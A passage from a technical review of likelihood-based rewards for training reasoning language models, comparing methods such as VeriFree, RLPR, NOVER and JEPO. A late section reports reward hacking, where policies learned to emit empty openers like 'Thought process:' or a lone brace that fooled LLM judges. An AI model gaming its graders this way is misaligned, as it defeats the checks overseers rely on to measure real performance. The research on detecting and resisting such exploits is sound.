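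The rule-based checker scored 0.95 on mathematics and 0.61 on general questions. Ma and colleagues' trained verifier scored 0.92 and 0.69. The mean probability beat the trained verifier by at least 2% on mathematics and 20% on general questions, and still beat it on both when computed with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters.

For a checker that returns only true or false, AUC is the average of two rates: how often it accepts correct answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. A rule that accepted 22% of correct answers, the rate Ma and colleagues measured, and no wrong ones would have an AUC of 0.61. If their trained verifier accepted 79% of correct answers here too, an AUC of 0.69 would mean it accepted about 40% of wrong ones. The samples differ, so this estimate is rough.

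Fifty questions per set is a small sample, though the gap on general questions is large. The bigger limitation is that no policy had been trained to maximize any of these scores, and a reward that ranks ordinary responses well can still fail once a policy has learned what raises it.

### What the mean gives up

VeriFree's reward is the policy's probability of writing the reference answer. The mean token probability does not have this interpretation. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is 0.54, although the policy would write that answer only about six times in a thousand. The mean gives credit for the later tokens even when the policy would almost never get as far as writing them.

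Easy tokens can also outweigh the token that matters. Suppose the reference is "the drug lowers blood pressure", with one token per word. One trace wrongly concludes that the drug raises blood pressure. The other is sound, but after it the policy would write "it lowers blood pressure".

| Trace | the | drug | lowers | blood | pressure | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.017 | 0.77 |
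| Sound, other wording | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.70 |

The mean ranks the wrong trace higher because an unexpected opening word lowers the mean as much as a wrong verb does. The product ranks the traces correctly, but only by a small margin.

On mathematics problems, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that policies trained on the mean scored within about a point of VeriFree's policies with greedy decoding, but 3 to 8 points lower with sampling.

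### Using only the order of the traces

Ranking is another way to stop one extreme value from dominating. NOVER, which predates RLPR by a month, scores each trace by the perplexity of the reference answer, where lower is better:

$$P=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_t\log\pi(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t})}{|y^*|\,\max(1,\,1+\log|z|)}\right)$$

It then discards the values and keeps the ranks. For tasks with one correct answer, the best trace gets 1 and the rest get 0. For open-ended tasks, eight traces get rewards of 1, 7/8 and so on down to 1/8, in rank order. The drawback is that the best of eight bad traces earns as much as the best of eight good ones.

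The term in $|z|$, the length of the trace, is meant to correct a length bias, but it favours long traces. With identical answer probabilities, a 1,000-token trace gets a lower perplexity than a 100-token one. This bias may have contributed to the instability that Liu and colleagues report. With only this reward and a format check, some runs came to produce overlong, garbled reasoning. Others shortened the trace to almost nothing, for example a keyword naming the subject of the problem.

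Liu and colleagues compute the perplexity with a slowly updated copy of the policy, give an extra reward to traces that are both shorter and better than others in the group, and give no reward to badly formatted outputs. They report that training with these three changes ran for more than 200,000 steps without either failure.

A separate adapter was trained for each of seven datasets, which ranged from science questions to social stories and translation. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3%, compared with 38.9% for supervised fine-tuning on the same examples and 46.4% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, which had no such task-specific training.

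Fine-tuning beat NOVER, 29.7% to 23.4%, on a dataset where some questions rest on a false premise, such as asking what a character thought of a conversation that happened in their absence. The right response to these questions is to decline. The policy rarely did so on its own, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy already produces. VeriFree's answer term would at least have trained the policy on the refusals in the data.

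### Scoring the answer the policy wrote

RLPR and NOVER ignore the policy's own answer when they compute the likelihood score. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, bring it back. Their reward for a written answer $y$ considers the traces that could have led to $y$ and averages the probability of the reference after them. With $M$ sampled traces, the estimate is

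$$R(y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z_j)}$$

An answer scores well if the traces that make it likely also make the reference likely. Take the question whose reference answer is "8/5", with one sound trace and one flawed trace:

| | "8/5" | "1.6" | "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the sound trace | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
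| Probability after the flawed trace | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Reward for writing this answer | 0.459 | 0.455 | 0.074 |

The equivalent form "1.6" earns almost as much reward as the reference, and no list of accepted answers is needed. In one of Xiao and colleagues' training examples, the question was whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference was "No". The policy's 16 answers took ten different forms, most of them full sentences, and all earned some reward.

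The method works only if the reference is more probable after sound traces than after flawed ones. If the flawed trace had given "8/5" probability 0.60 and "2" probability 0.40, as in the earlier example where VeriFree preferred the worse trace, then "2" would receive a reward of 0.59, more than either correct form. The method also needs traces that don't fix the wording of the answer. If every trace that leads to "1.6" already contains "1.6", the reference is improbable after all of them and the correct answer receives little reward.

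Wrong answers can also get substantial credit. On a counting problem whose answer is 14, the policy's answers of 14, 13 and 94 scored 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score for 13 to its numerical closeness to 14 and regard it as useful partial credit. More likely, 13 comes from an off-by-one error in the same method, so traces that lead to it also make 14 plausible.

This reward's average over the policy's answers equals the probability of an exact match, as VeriFree's does. It can still tolerate paraphrases because Xiao and colleagues hold the reward fixed when they compute the gradient. If they also differentiated through it, the expected update would be the same as for exact matching.

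They trained Qwen3 base models on 50,000 non-mathematical questions and averaged six benchmarks, four of them in mathematics:

| Reward | 4B model | 8B model | Training time, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 45.2 hours |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 58.7 hours |
| Rule-based | 47.6 | 51.7 | 54.7 hours |
| Trained verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 57.5 hours |
| Conditional expectation, $M=4$ | 48.0 | | 55.6 hours |
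| Conditional expectation, $M=16$ | 48.7 | 52.3 | 67.4 hours |
| Rule and conditional expectation ($M=16$) averaged | 49.0 | 52.5 | |

The new reward beat the trained verifier by 1.0 and 0.5 points, but the 4-billion-parameter run took 17% longer because the program has to score every distinct answer after every trace. With training on mathematics problems instead, the new reward was 0.1 and 0.3 points behind the rules, as one would expect where rules already recognise most equivalent answers.

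### Rewarding answers that differ from the reference

*DARL*, from January 2026, starts from the complaint that RLPR ties the policy too closely to the reference wording. It keeps RLPR's mean probability, written here as $r(\cdot)$, and compares the score of the reference with the score of the policy's own answer after the same trace:

$$\Delta=\max\big(r(y^*)-r(y),\,0\big),\qquad \bar r=\alpha\,r(y^*)+\beta\,\Delta\;\mathbb{1}\!\left[\Delta\le\frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}\right]$$

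The bonus goes to answers that are slightly less probable than the reference, on the assumption that two answers with similar scores probably mean the same thing. Similar scores are weak evidence of shared meaning, since a policy can also give similar scores to two conflicting answers.

On seven benchmarks of logic, code and writing, the Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 46.5, compared with 37.0 for RLPR. On six reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 51.3 and RLPR averaged 50.0. Nearly all of that difference came from AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition.

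The diversity bonus probably explains only part of the larger gain. With the default settings of $\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=10$, the bonus can never exceed a thousandth of $r(y^*)$. It can matter only when the traces' main scores nearly tie and GRPO magnifies the small differences between them. On three of the seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 52.8 in the main comparison, but an ablation run with $\beta=0$, which should amount to RLPR, averaged 59.2. Adding the bonus raised this to 62.6, so about two-thirds of the improvement over RLPR's main-comparison average was present without it. The main table also lists five scores for General-Reasoner that are identical to those of an untrained Llama model, which looks like a copying error.

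Paraphrases of the reference answers provide more direct evidence that answers became more varied. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and a manual check of 2,000 found them all valid. The policy trained with the bonus gave them a higher probability than the RLPR policy did. RLPR's lead over VeriFree does not hold on the same logic, code and writing benchmarks, where VeriFree averaged 43.6 and RLPR averaged 37.0.

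### Giving credit to steps and tokens

All of these rewards give one number to a whole trace, so a good first step in a failed attempt loses probability along with the mistake that followed. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, try to score the steps without a separate judge:

1. The policy sees the question and the reference answer, and writes several chains of reasoning that connect them.
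2. The program keeps the chain after which the reference answer is most probable.
3. It cuts each ordinary trace into steps of equal length. After each step except the last, it measures how much the trace so far raises the log-probability of some remaining part of the kept chain, compared with a masked version of the trace.
4. The last step's score is the log-probability of the reference answer. A weighted average of all the scores, with later steps counting more, becomes the reward.

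This reward applies only when every correctly formatted attempt at a question fails. Otherwise the method uses an ordinary outcome reward, so it still needs a way to compare answers.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, P2S scored 70.7 averaged over three model judges, against 67.6 for RLPR and 63.3 for VeriFree. Without the step reward it scored 68.4, so a simple outcome reward based on word overlap was enough to beat RLPR on these short answers. When Zhong and colleagues chose the model chain at random, the score fell to 66.2, lower than with no step reward. On medical questions, P2S scored 24.3, only 2.5 points above the untrained model.

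Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, go down to single tokens. The logarithm of the reference answer's probability sets the advantage $A_i$ of the whole trace. For each token of the trace, the program then compares two log-probabilities: one from the policy when the prompt includes the correct answer, and one from a frozen copy that sees only the question. Tokens that fit the answer unusually well get more credit:

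$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\lambda\,|A_i|\,\omega_{i,t},\qquad -1\le\omega_{i,t}\le 1$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, a token's advantage stays within 10% of the trace's advantage and cannot change sign. These limits affect only a few per cent of tokens, but when Piao and Park added the raw token scores without them, the average on general benchmarks fell from 36.4 to 34.3 and training became erratic. With the limits, the average rose to 37.0.

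The same 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 31.5 to 34.0 on mathematics and science, but more than half of the gain came from four extra correct answers on a 40-problem competition set. Much of the rest came from GPQA, where the score rose from 15.4 to 20.5, still below the 25% expected from guessing. Piao and Park also warn that a token may fit the answer because of its formatting or because it gives the answer away, rather than because it advances the reasoning.

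## Long answers, log-probability and the disappearance of the reasoning trace

If every token of a 200-token proof has probability 0.7, the whole proof has a probability of about $10^{-31}$. A better reasoning trace might raise each token to 0.71, which makes the proof 17 times more probable, at about $2\times10^{-30}$. If the reward is this probability, both values are effectively zero compared with the rewards from easier questions. Their logarithms are −71.3 and −68.5, so a reward based on the logarithm still distinguishes the two traces.

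RLPR's mean token probability also works for long answers (0.70 against 0.71), but it isn't the probability of any event. The logarithm follows from a standard statistical argument.

### The trace as a hidden variable

A data set of questions and answers doesn't record the reasoning that connects them. Statisticians call an unrecorded quantity like this a hidden, or latent, variable, and they average over its possible values. Here that means raising the probability of the reference answer averaged over all the traces the policy might write. The logarithm of this average is hard to optimise directly, because a finite sample of traces gives a biased estimate of its gradient. Jensen's inequality supplies a substitute. Since the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

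$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

Maximising the right-hand side means rewarding each trace with $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$. Suppose the policy writes two traces equally often, and the reference answer has probability 0.8 after one and 0.1 after the other. The left side is log 0.45, or −0.80, and the right side is −1.26. The gap closes when the answer has the same probability after every trace. This happens if all the traces are equally good, but also if the policy stops writing traces.

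The gradient resembles VeriFree's, with a reasoning term and an answer term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\Big]$$

VeriFree weights the answer term of its gradient by the probability of the reference answer, which is so close to zero for a long proof that the term effectively vanishes. If the reward is the log-probability instead, the answer term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the same full weight whether the reasoning trace was good or bad.

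*Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used this bound in LaTRO, with 16 traces per question and a penalty for drifting from the original model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B improved from 47.8% to 67.3%, Phi-3.5-mini from 72.9% to 87.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 76.8% to 80.1%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 57.2%, 75.8% and 73.2% respectively. Chen and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for both methods, so all the trained scores are somewhat inflated. GSM8K answers are single numbers, so these results don't show whether the logarithm helps with long answers.

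LaTRO simplifies the problem by sampling traces from the policy itself. A more complete method would sample them from a distribution conditioned on the answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TRICE, a 2023 method that does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from distributions too complicated to sample directly.

### JEPO's tighter bound

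Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, reduce the gap by averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm. With $p_i=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_i)$, their method, JEPO, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big]$$

With $n=1$ this is Jensen's bound again. As $n$ grows, the bound tightens towards the true log-probability. The advantage of each trace is the amount by which including it raises the log of the average:

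$$A_i=\log\frac1n\sum_{j}p_j-\log\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}p_j$$

For the traces at 0.8 and 0.1, the advantages are +1.50 and −0.58, compared with +2.08 and −2.08 in the single-trace version. JEPO rescales advantages afterwards, so only their proportions matter. A bad trace therefore receives only a small penalty when another trace is good. In the answer term, each trace is now weighted in proportion to its $p_i$, here 0.89 and 0.11, so the policy learns the answer mostly from the trace that supports it.

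Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four traces per question. On MATH, JEPO roughly matched reinforcement learning with a symbolic checker, and the larger model did slightly better with JEPO, at about 70%. They also used 22,000 problems from the Numina collection, where the checker couldn't handle at least 40% of the answers. There, JEPO improved more slowly on the checker's score but scored slightly higher after a language-model judge re-examined the rejected answers. A hybrid, which used JEPO only on questions where every attempt failed the check, scored well on both measures.

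Tang and colleagues extracted about 58,000 proofs from Numina and measured how much probability the trained policies assigned to held-out reference proofs. JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning at both model sizes, whether compared after the same number of passes through the data or at the end of training. Each pass took far more computation with JEPO because it had to generate four traces per proof. Nobody graded proofs written by the policies, so the result shows that they predicted reference proofs better, not whether they could prove more.

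Much of the improvement came from the answer term. When Tang and colleagues cut its weight to 0.01, progress on the proofs was much slower, and when they removed the term, the policy levelled off at a worse value. On MATH, a small weight worked better, because a large one seemed to make the policy memorise answers regardless of the trace's content.

### Short answers: similar accuracy, different perplexity

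Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the whole family of likelihood rewards at Meta. They trained the same two 3-billion-parameter models on two datasets with short, checkable answers (MATH and the larger DeepScaleR) and two with long answers (proofs from Numina and general instructions from Alpaca). Their supervised baseline predicts the answer from the question without a reasoning trace.

For the short answers, they also measured the reference answer's perplexity, without NOVER's adjustment for trace length. A perplexity of 2 means the policy is as uncertain about each token as it would be about a coin toss.

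| Reward | Llama, MATH: greedy | sampled | perplexity | Qwen, DeepScaleR: greedy | sampled | perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (0/1) | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| VeriFree | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Mean probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 39.2 | 28.8 | 2.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 1.8 |
| Supervised, no trace | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

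The choice of reward hardly affects accuracy with greedy decoding, but with sampling, the log-probability reward scored 7 to 13 points below ordinary reinforcement learning across the four combinations of model and data set. The log-probability reward heavily penalizes a policy that gives the reference answer almost no probability, so the policy learns to give some probability to every plausible answer. This produces good perplexity but poor sampled accuracy, because sampling then picks the less likely answers too often.

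Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning have poor perplexity partly because some reasoning traces leave them confident in a wrong answer. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the reference answer's probability over 32 traces, the perplexity of the Llama model trained this way fell from about 17 to 7.5 on DeepScaleR. The perplexity of the model trained with log-probability rewards fell only from 2.3 to 2.2.

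JEPO's added complexity made no consistent difference to greedy accuracy, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that it isn't worthwhile. Under sampling, however, JEPO beat plain log-probability by 3.5 to 6 points in all four comparisons where both used a group size of four.

On MATH, the supervised baseline predicted the reference answers far better than ordinary reinforcement learning did, with a perplexity of 2.6 against 13.9, but solved only a third as many problems. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy can produce correct answers. This matters for long answers such as proofs, where perplexity is the main measure available.

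### Why RLPR found a large gap between rewards

When sequence likelihood replaced mean probability as the reward, RLPR's policy performed worse than the untrained model, but greedy accuracy in the Meta study hardly changed. Neither study isolates the cause, though their set-ups differ in at least three relevant ways.

One difference is the data. Answers in MATH and DeepScaleR are short and mostly have a standard form, while RLPR trained on web questions with longer, more loosely worded answers. Another difference is that Kwiatkowski and colleagues use a term, absent from RLPR, that trains the policy on the reference answer under every likelihood reward. This can quickly raise a tiny probability into a useful range.

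The baseline may also matter. RLPR used GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues used RLOO, which doesn't. If seven traces score 0.001 and an eighth scores 0.01, RLOO gives the eighth an advantage of 0.009, but GRPO gives it +2.65, as large as if it were the only correct answer of the eight. If such differences mostly reflect wording, GRPO turns them into large updates in arbitrary directions. That could explain how a policy ended up worse than it started, and repeating RLPR's comparison with RLOO instead of GRPO would test this.

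### On long answers the trace disappears

| | Llama, proofs: perplexity | trace length (tokens) | Qwen, Alpaca: perplexity | trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 | 474 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Supervised, no trace | 3.04 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.44 | 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.45 | 17 |
| Mean probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.46 | 15 |
| VeriFree | 3.62 | 470 | 3.66 | 17 |

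On long answers, models trained with the log-probability reward improved, while those trained with VeriFree learned little or nothing. However, the log-probability reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, and it did so by nearly eliminating the reasoning trace. Trace lengths include about five formatting tokens, so a nine-token trace contains perhaps four tokens of text. Rewarding mean probability had the same effect, so the logarithm alone isn't the cause. Models trained with VeriFree kept their traces on the proofs because they never learned anything from the proofs.

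Averaging over 32 traces left the log-probability policy's predictions on proofs unchanged to four decimal places. The answer had the same probability under every trace, which closes Jensen's gap in a degenerate way. JEPO's bound has a smaller gap, and its traces on the proofs stayed somewhat longer, but at 34 tokens they still contained very little reasoning.

When models were trained with log-probability rewards on short answers, their reasoning traces also shrank at first, but then recovered to several hundred tokens. They recovered even with four traces per question, the number used for long answers, so the small group size can't explain why the traces disappeared on long answers.

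### Explanations and failed remedies

Kwiatkowski and colleagues can explain the initial drop. Before training, they sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems and compared traces for the same problem. On both MATH and the proofs, shorter traces tended to give the reference answer a higher log-probability. RLOO also compares traces for the same problem, so training favours the shorter ones. On MATH, when they used the probability instead of its logarithm, its correlation with trace length was slightly positive, and VeriFree's traces showed no drop on that dataset.

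It is harder to explain why the traces never come back on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that good long traces may take longer to learn because one reward is shared among more tokens. They point out two problems with this explanation. It doesn't account for why log-probability causes the drop on short answers when VeriFree doesn't, and it implies that forcing traces to stay long should help. They also suggest, but didn't test, that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, which a three-token answer is too short to allow.

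The way the reward is calculated may be another cause. Suppose a trace finds the key idea of a 200-token proof and raises the probability of one decisive token from 0.05 to 0.6. This adds 2.5 to the log-probability. Raising all 200 tokens from 0.70 to 0.71, by matching the style of the data set slightly better, adds 2.8. The program also scores each token given the earlier part of the reference proof, so once the proof has revealed its approach, a trace can add little. A trace that works out a different valid proof can even lower the score. Over most of a long answer, the trace may therefore raise the log-probability by less than its disruption lowers it.

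Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They strengthened the penalty for drifting from the original model. The traces stayed longer, but the policy predicted the reference answers less well.
- They penalised every token by which a trace fell short of a threshold, with thresholds from 100 to 500 tokens. The outcome was the same.
- They gave the Llama model a warm start on the proofs. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it to predict the reference proofs after traces that it had written itself, so that it would get used to having a trace there. The traces then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning.

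These results seem to contradict JEPO's success on proofs, but the training runs were very different. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues trained about ten times longer. The JEPO runs also used batches of 64 or 128 questions instead of 8, a learning rate 25 times lower, and larger models. Tang and colleagues describe the traces on proofs as high-level outlines, so the traces evidently survived. Both findings can be true if reasoning before a long proof helps only after a great deal of training. In that case, the practical question is whether the same computation would do more good elsewhere, which can't be settled by a comparison at equal numbers of passes through the data.

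### Rewarding better predictions of existing text

Any text can serve as a reference answer to the text before it, which opens up far more data than question-and-answer sets. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, applied this to novels. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about them and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the real next chapter $y$ with and without the plan $a$, and the reward depends on the percentage improvement in perplexity (PPL):

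$$I=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x,a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

An improvement below 0.05% gets a reward of 0, and larger improvements get 0.5, 0.9 or 1, with the full reward starting at 2%. Gurung and Lapata call the method VR-CLI. It prevents the shortcut that the Meta policies found. Because the objective has no answer term, the policy can't raise its reward by learning the style of the chapters directly. An empty plan also gets a reward of 0.

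The training set contained 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. The gains in perplexity were small. On science fiction, plans from the untrained model improved it by 0.68% and plans from the trained policy by 1.68%. People who work in creative writing then compared chapters that the frozen model wrote with and without plans. They preferred chapters based on the trained policy's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on the untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison covered only 20 chapters, which is too few to distinguish 64.7% from an even split. Improvement in perplexity correlated with the readers' preferences at 0.33, a weak but real link between this kind of reward and quality. JEPO's experiments on proofs provide no equivalent evidence.

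Supervised fine-tuning did badly here. The fine-tuned model repeated itself, and readers preferred the trained policy's chapters 90% of the time. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, removing the answer term made the policy worse at predicting proofs. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since a thousand chapters are easier to overfit than 58,000 proofs.

Two other methods ask the policy to reason before predicting the next token of existing text. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed at Microsoft, the policy reasons and then writes its prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. A small model first picks out the positions where the next token is hard to guess, so training focuses on positions where reasoning might help.

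Training started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the hardest tokens, this model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly, but only 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it reached 23.8% with reasoning. As in the Meta study, traces hurt prediction at first, but here training reversed the effect. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. Despite the method's name, the training text consisted of 4,428 competition problems with solutions rather than text from the open web.

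Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the 0/1 reward with a log-probability. The policy writes a thought $c$ before a token $x_t$, and its reward is the gain over a slowly updated copy $\bar p$ that predicts the token without thinking:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Only the thought's tokens receive updates. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the copy's lag helps prevent reward exploitation. But the copy's score cancels out when they subtract the group's mean reward, as RLPR's no-reasoning score would without the clipping.

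After RLP on a billion tokens, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 36.0 on mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on the same text. After both models went through identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they scored 42.5 and 39.9, so the lead narrowed from 5.1 points to 2.6. With a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the lead over the baseline also shrank after this later training, from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the early gain probably came from things that later training would have taught anyway, such as how to set out an answer.

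The remaining lead is still interesting because RLP did well even after allowing for the large amount of computation needed to sample thoughts. In a separate run on 170 million tokens, RLP averaged 43.4, while ordinary training with the same computation, on 35 times as much text, averaged 38.0. RLP also beat Hatamizadeh and colleagues' own run of Reinforcement Pre-Training by 42.9 to 35.7 at equal computation.

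Long thoughts remained useful in RLP. With a limit of 64 tokens per thought, the average score was 11.5, far below that of the untrained model. It rose to 42.2 with a limit of 2,048 tokens and then levelled off. On proofs, by contrast, the traces were nine tokens long. Two features of RLP could explain the difference. Its reward concerns one token instead of hundreds, and it has no answer term to make the trace unnecessary.

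Predicting the next token is still only a proxy for solving a reasoning problem. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) makes this criticism of the whole approach and uses verifiable rewards instead. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) still trains on existing text, but its target is the next sequence rather than the next token. It first fine-tunes the model on text that a teacher model has annotated with thoughts, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the thoughts that come before the next sequence.

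### Keeping traces that matter to the answer

Traces can also collapse under ordinary GRPO. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), their length fell sharply after about 70 steps as the policy began guessing. A bonus for length produced repetitive nonsense up to the context limit, and a penalty for missing a target length produced fluent filler followed by a guess. The proposed fix rewards length only when the final answer is correct, which requires a way of checking the answer that proofs and essays lack. VR-CLI's threshold is the nearest equivalent without a verifier, since a plan gets no reward unless it improves the prediction.

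Length is a crude measure of whether reasoning is useful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much the answer depends on the trace. When training began directly with reinforcement learning, this score fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. When supervised fine-tuning on 64 expert traces came first, the score ended at about 0.4, and using 512 traces did not raise it further. A second score, for whether the trace contains enough for a verifier to work with, rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65 with 64 traces and 0.75 with 512.

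These experiments used outcome rewards, so they don't show that fine-tuning on expert traces first would preserve reasoning under a likelihood reward. They do suggest it as a possible remedy. It would teach the policy to write useful reasoning before the reward starts to favour short traces, whereas the Meta warm start trained the model to predict answers after its own unimproved traces.

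## What a policy can exploit in a likelihood reward and in a trained judge

One reason Zhou and colleagues gave for removing the verifier is that a policy can learn to fool it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run in which this happened. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared each answer with the reference. The policy's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", but the judge kept marking them correct.

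Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges real questions and reference answers, along with ten such empty answers, including punctuation marks and a blank space. The table shows the percentage of these empty answers that each judge accepted on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | "Thought process:" | Average of ten empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 67.0 | 51.4 |
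| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 10.4 |
| Ma and colleagues' verifier, 1.5B | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Claude 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues' own judge, 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Ma and colleagues had measured only how often their verifier wrongly rejects an answer. The verifier does fairly well here, but on MATH problems it accepted a single blank space 66.8% of the time. To train the judge in the last row, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of wrong answers, each containing only the first sentence of a solution. Gupta and Joshi point out that this judge was tested offline, so no policy was training against it and finding new ways to exploit it.

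Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tracked the damage over a full training run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, checking its answers with rules first and using a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. When the second checker was an off-the-shelf model, the policy's average score over six benchmarks peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 with rules alone.

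They then fine-tuned the second model as a verifier. This made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but around step 450 the policy began to output a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The training reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades on a sample of the outputs, used as a check, fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. Even the best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6. A different trained verifier, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first, was much more robust, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

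The off-the-shelf model was also vulnerable, accepting empty symbols in 24% of Huang and colleagues' attack tests. The policy never exploited this, perhaps because it never found the trick. An experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe supports this explanation. Researchers made an arithmetic checker accept any response containing a chosen trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was the opener "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because a real attempt earned more reward. Chance also matters. With one yes-or-no judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

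Milder damage is easier to miss. In the medical runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward from a weak judge rose sharply, but the score on HealthBench, an independent benchmark of medical answers, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the score was still rising when the run ended.

These studies mostly rely on a second judge to estimate the true score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) instead uses a task that a program can check exactly. It trains a 4-billion-parameter policy on deliberately degraded verifiers and scores every output with the exact one. In every replication run, training with the main lenient verifier produced lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs.

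### What a likelihood reward removes

None of these tricks works on a likelihood reward, because no judge grades a generated answer. If a policy trained with VeriFree writes "Thought process:" and stops, that text becomes its reasoning trace, and the reward is the probability the policy then assigns to the reference answer. That is roughly the reward it would get for answering without any reasoning.

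VeriFree offers stronger protection because its reward equals the policy's probability of writing the reference answer. The average reward on a set of questions therefore can't rise unless exact-match accuracy on those questions also rises. A policy that exploits a judge raises its reward without becoming more accurate. RLPR ties reward to accuracy less closely than VeriFree does, because the mean token probability can be high for an answer that the policy would almost never write.

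The fixed reference is essential to this protection. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a bonus for the probability that a fixed model gave to the policy's *own* response. The policy learned to write predictable text. Its responses became very repetitive and grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Confidence rewards can be exploited in the same way.

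### Stating, listing and guessing answers

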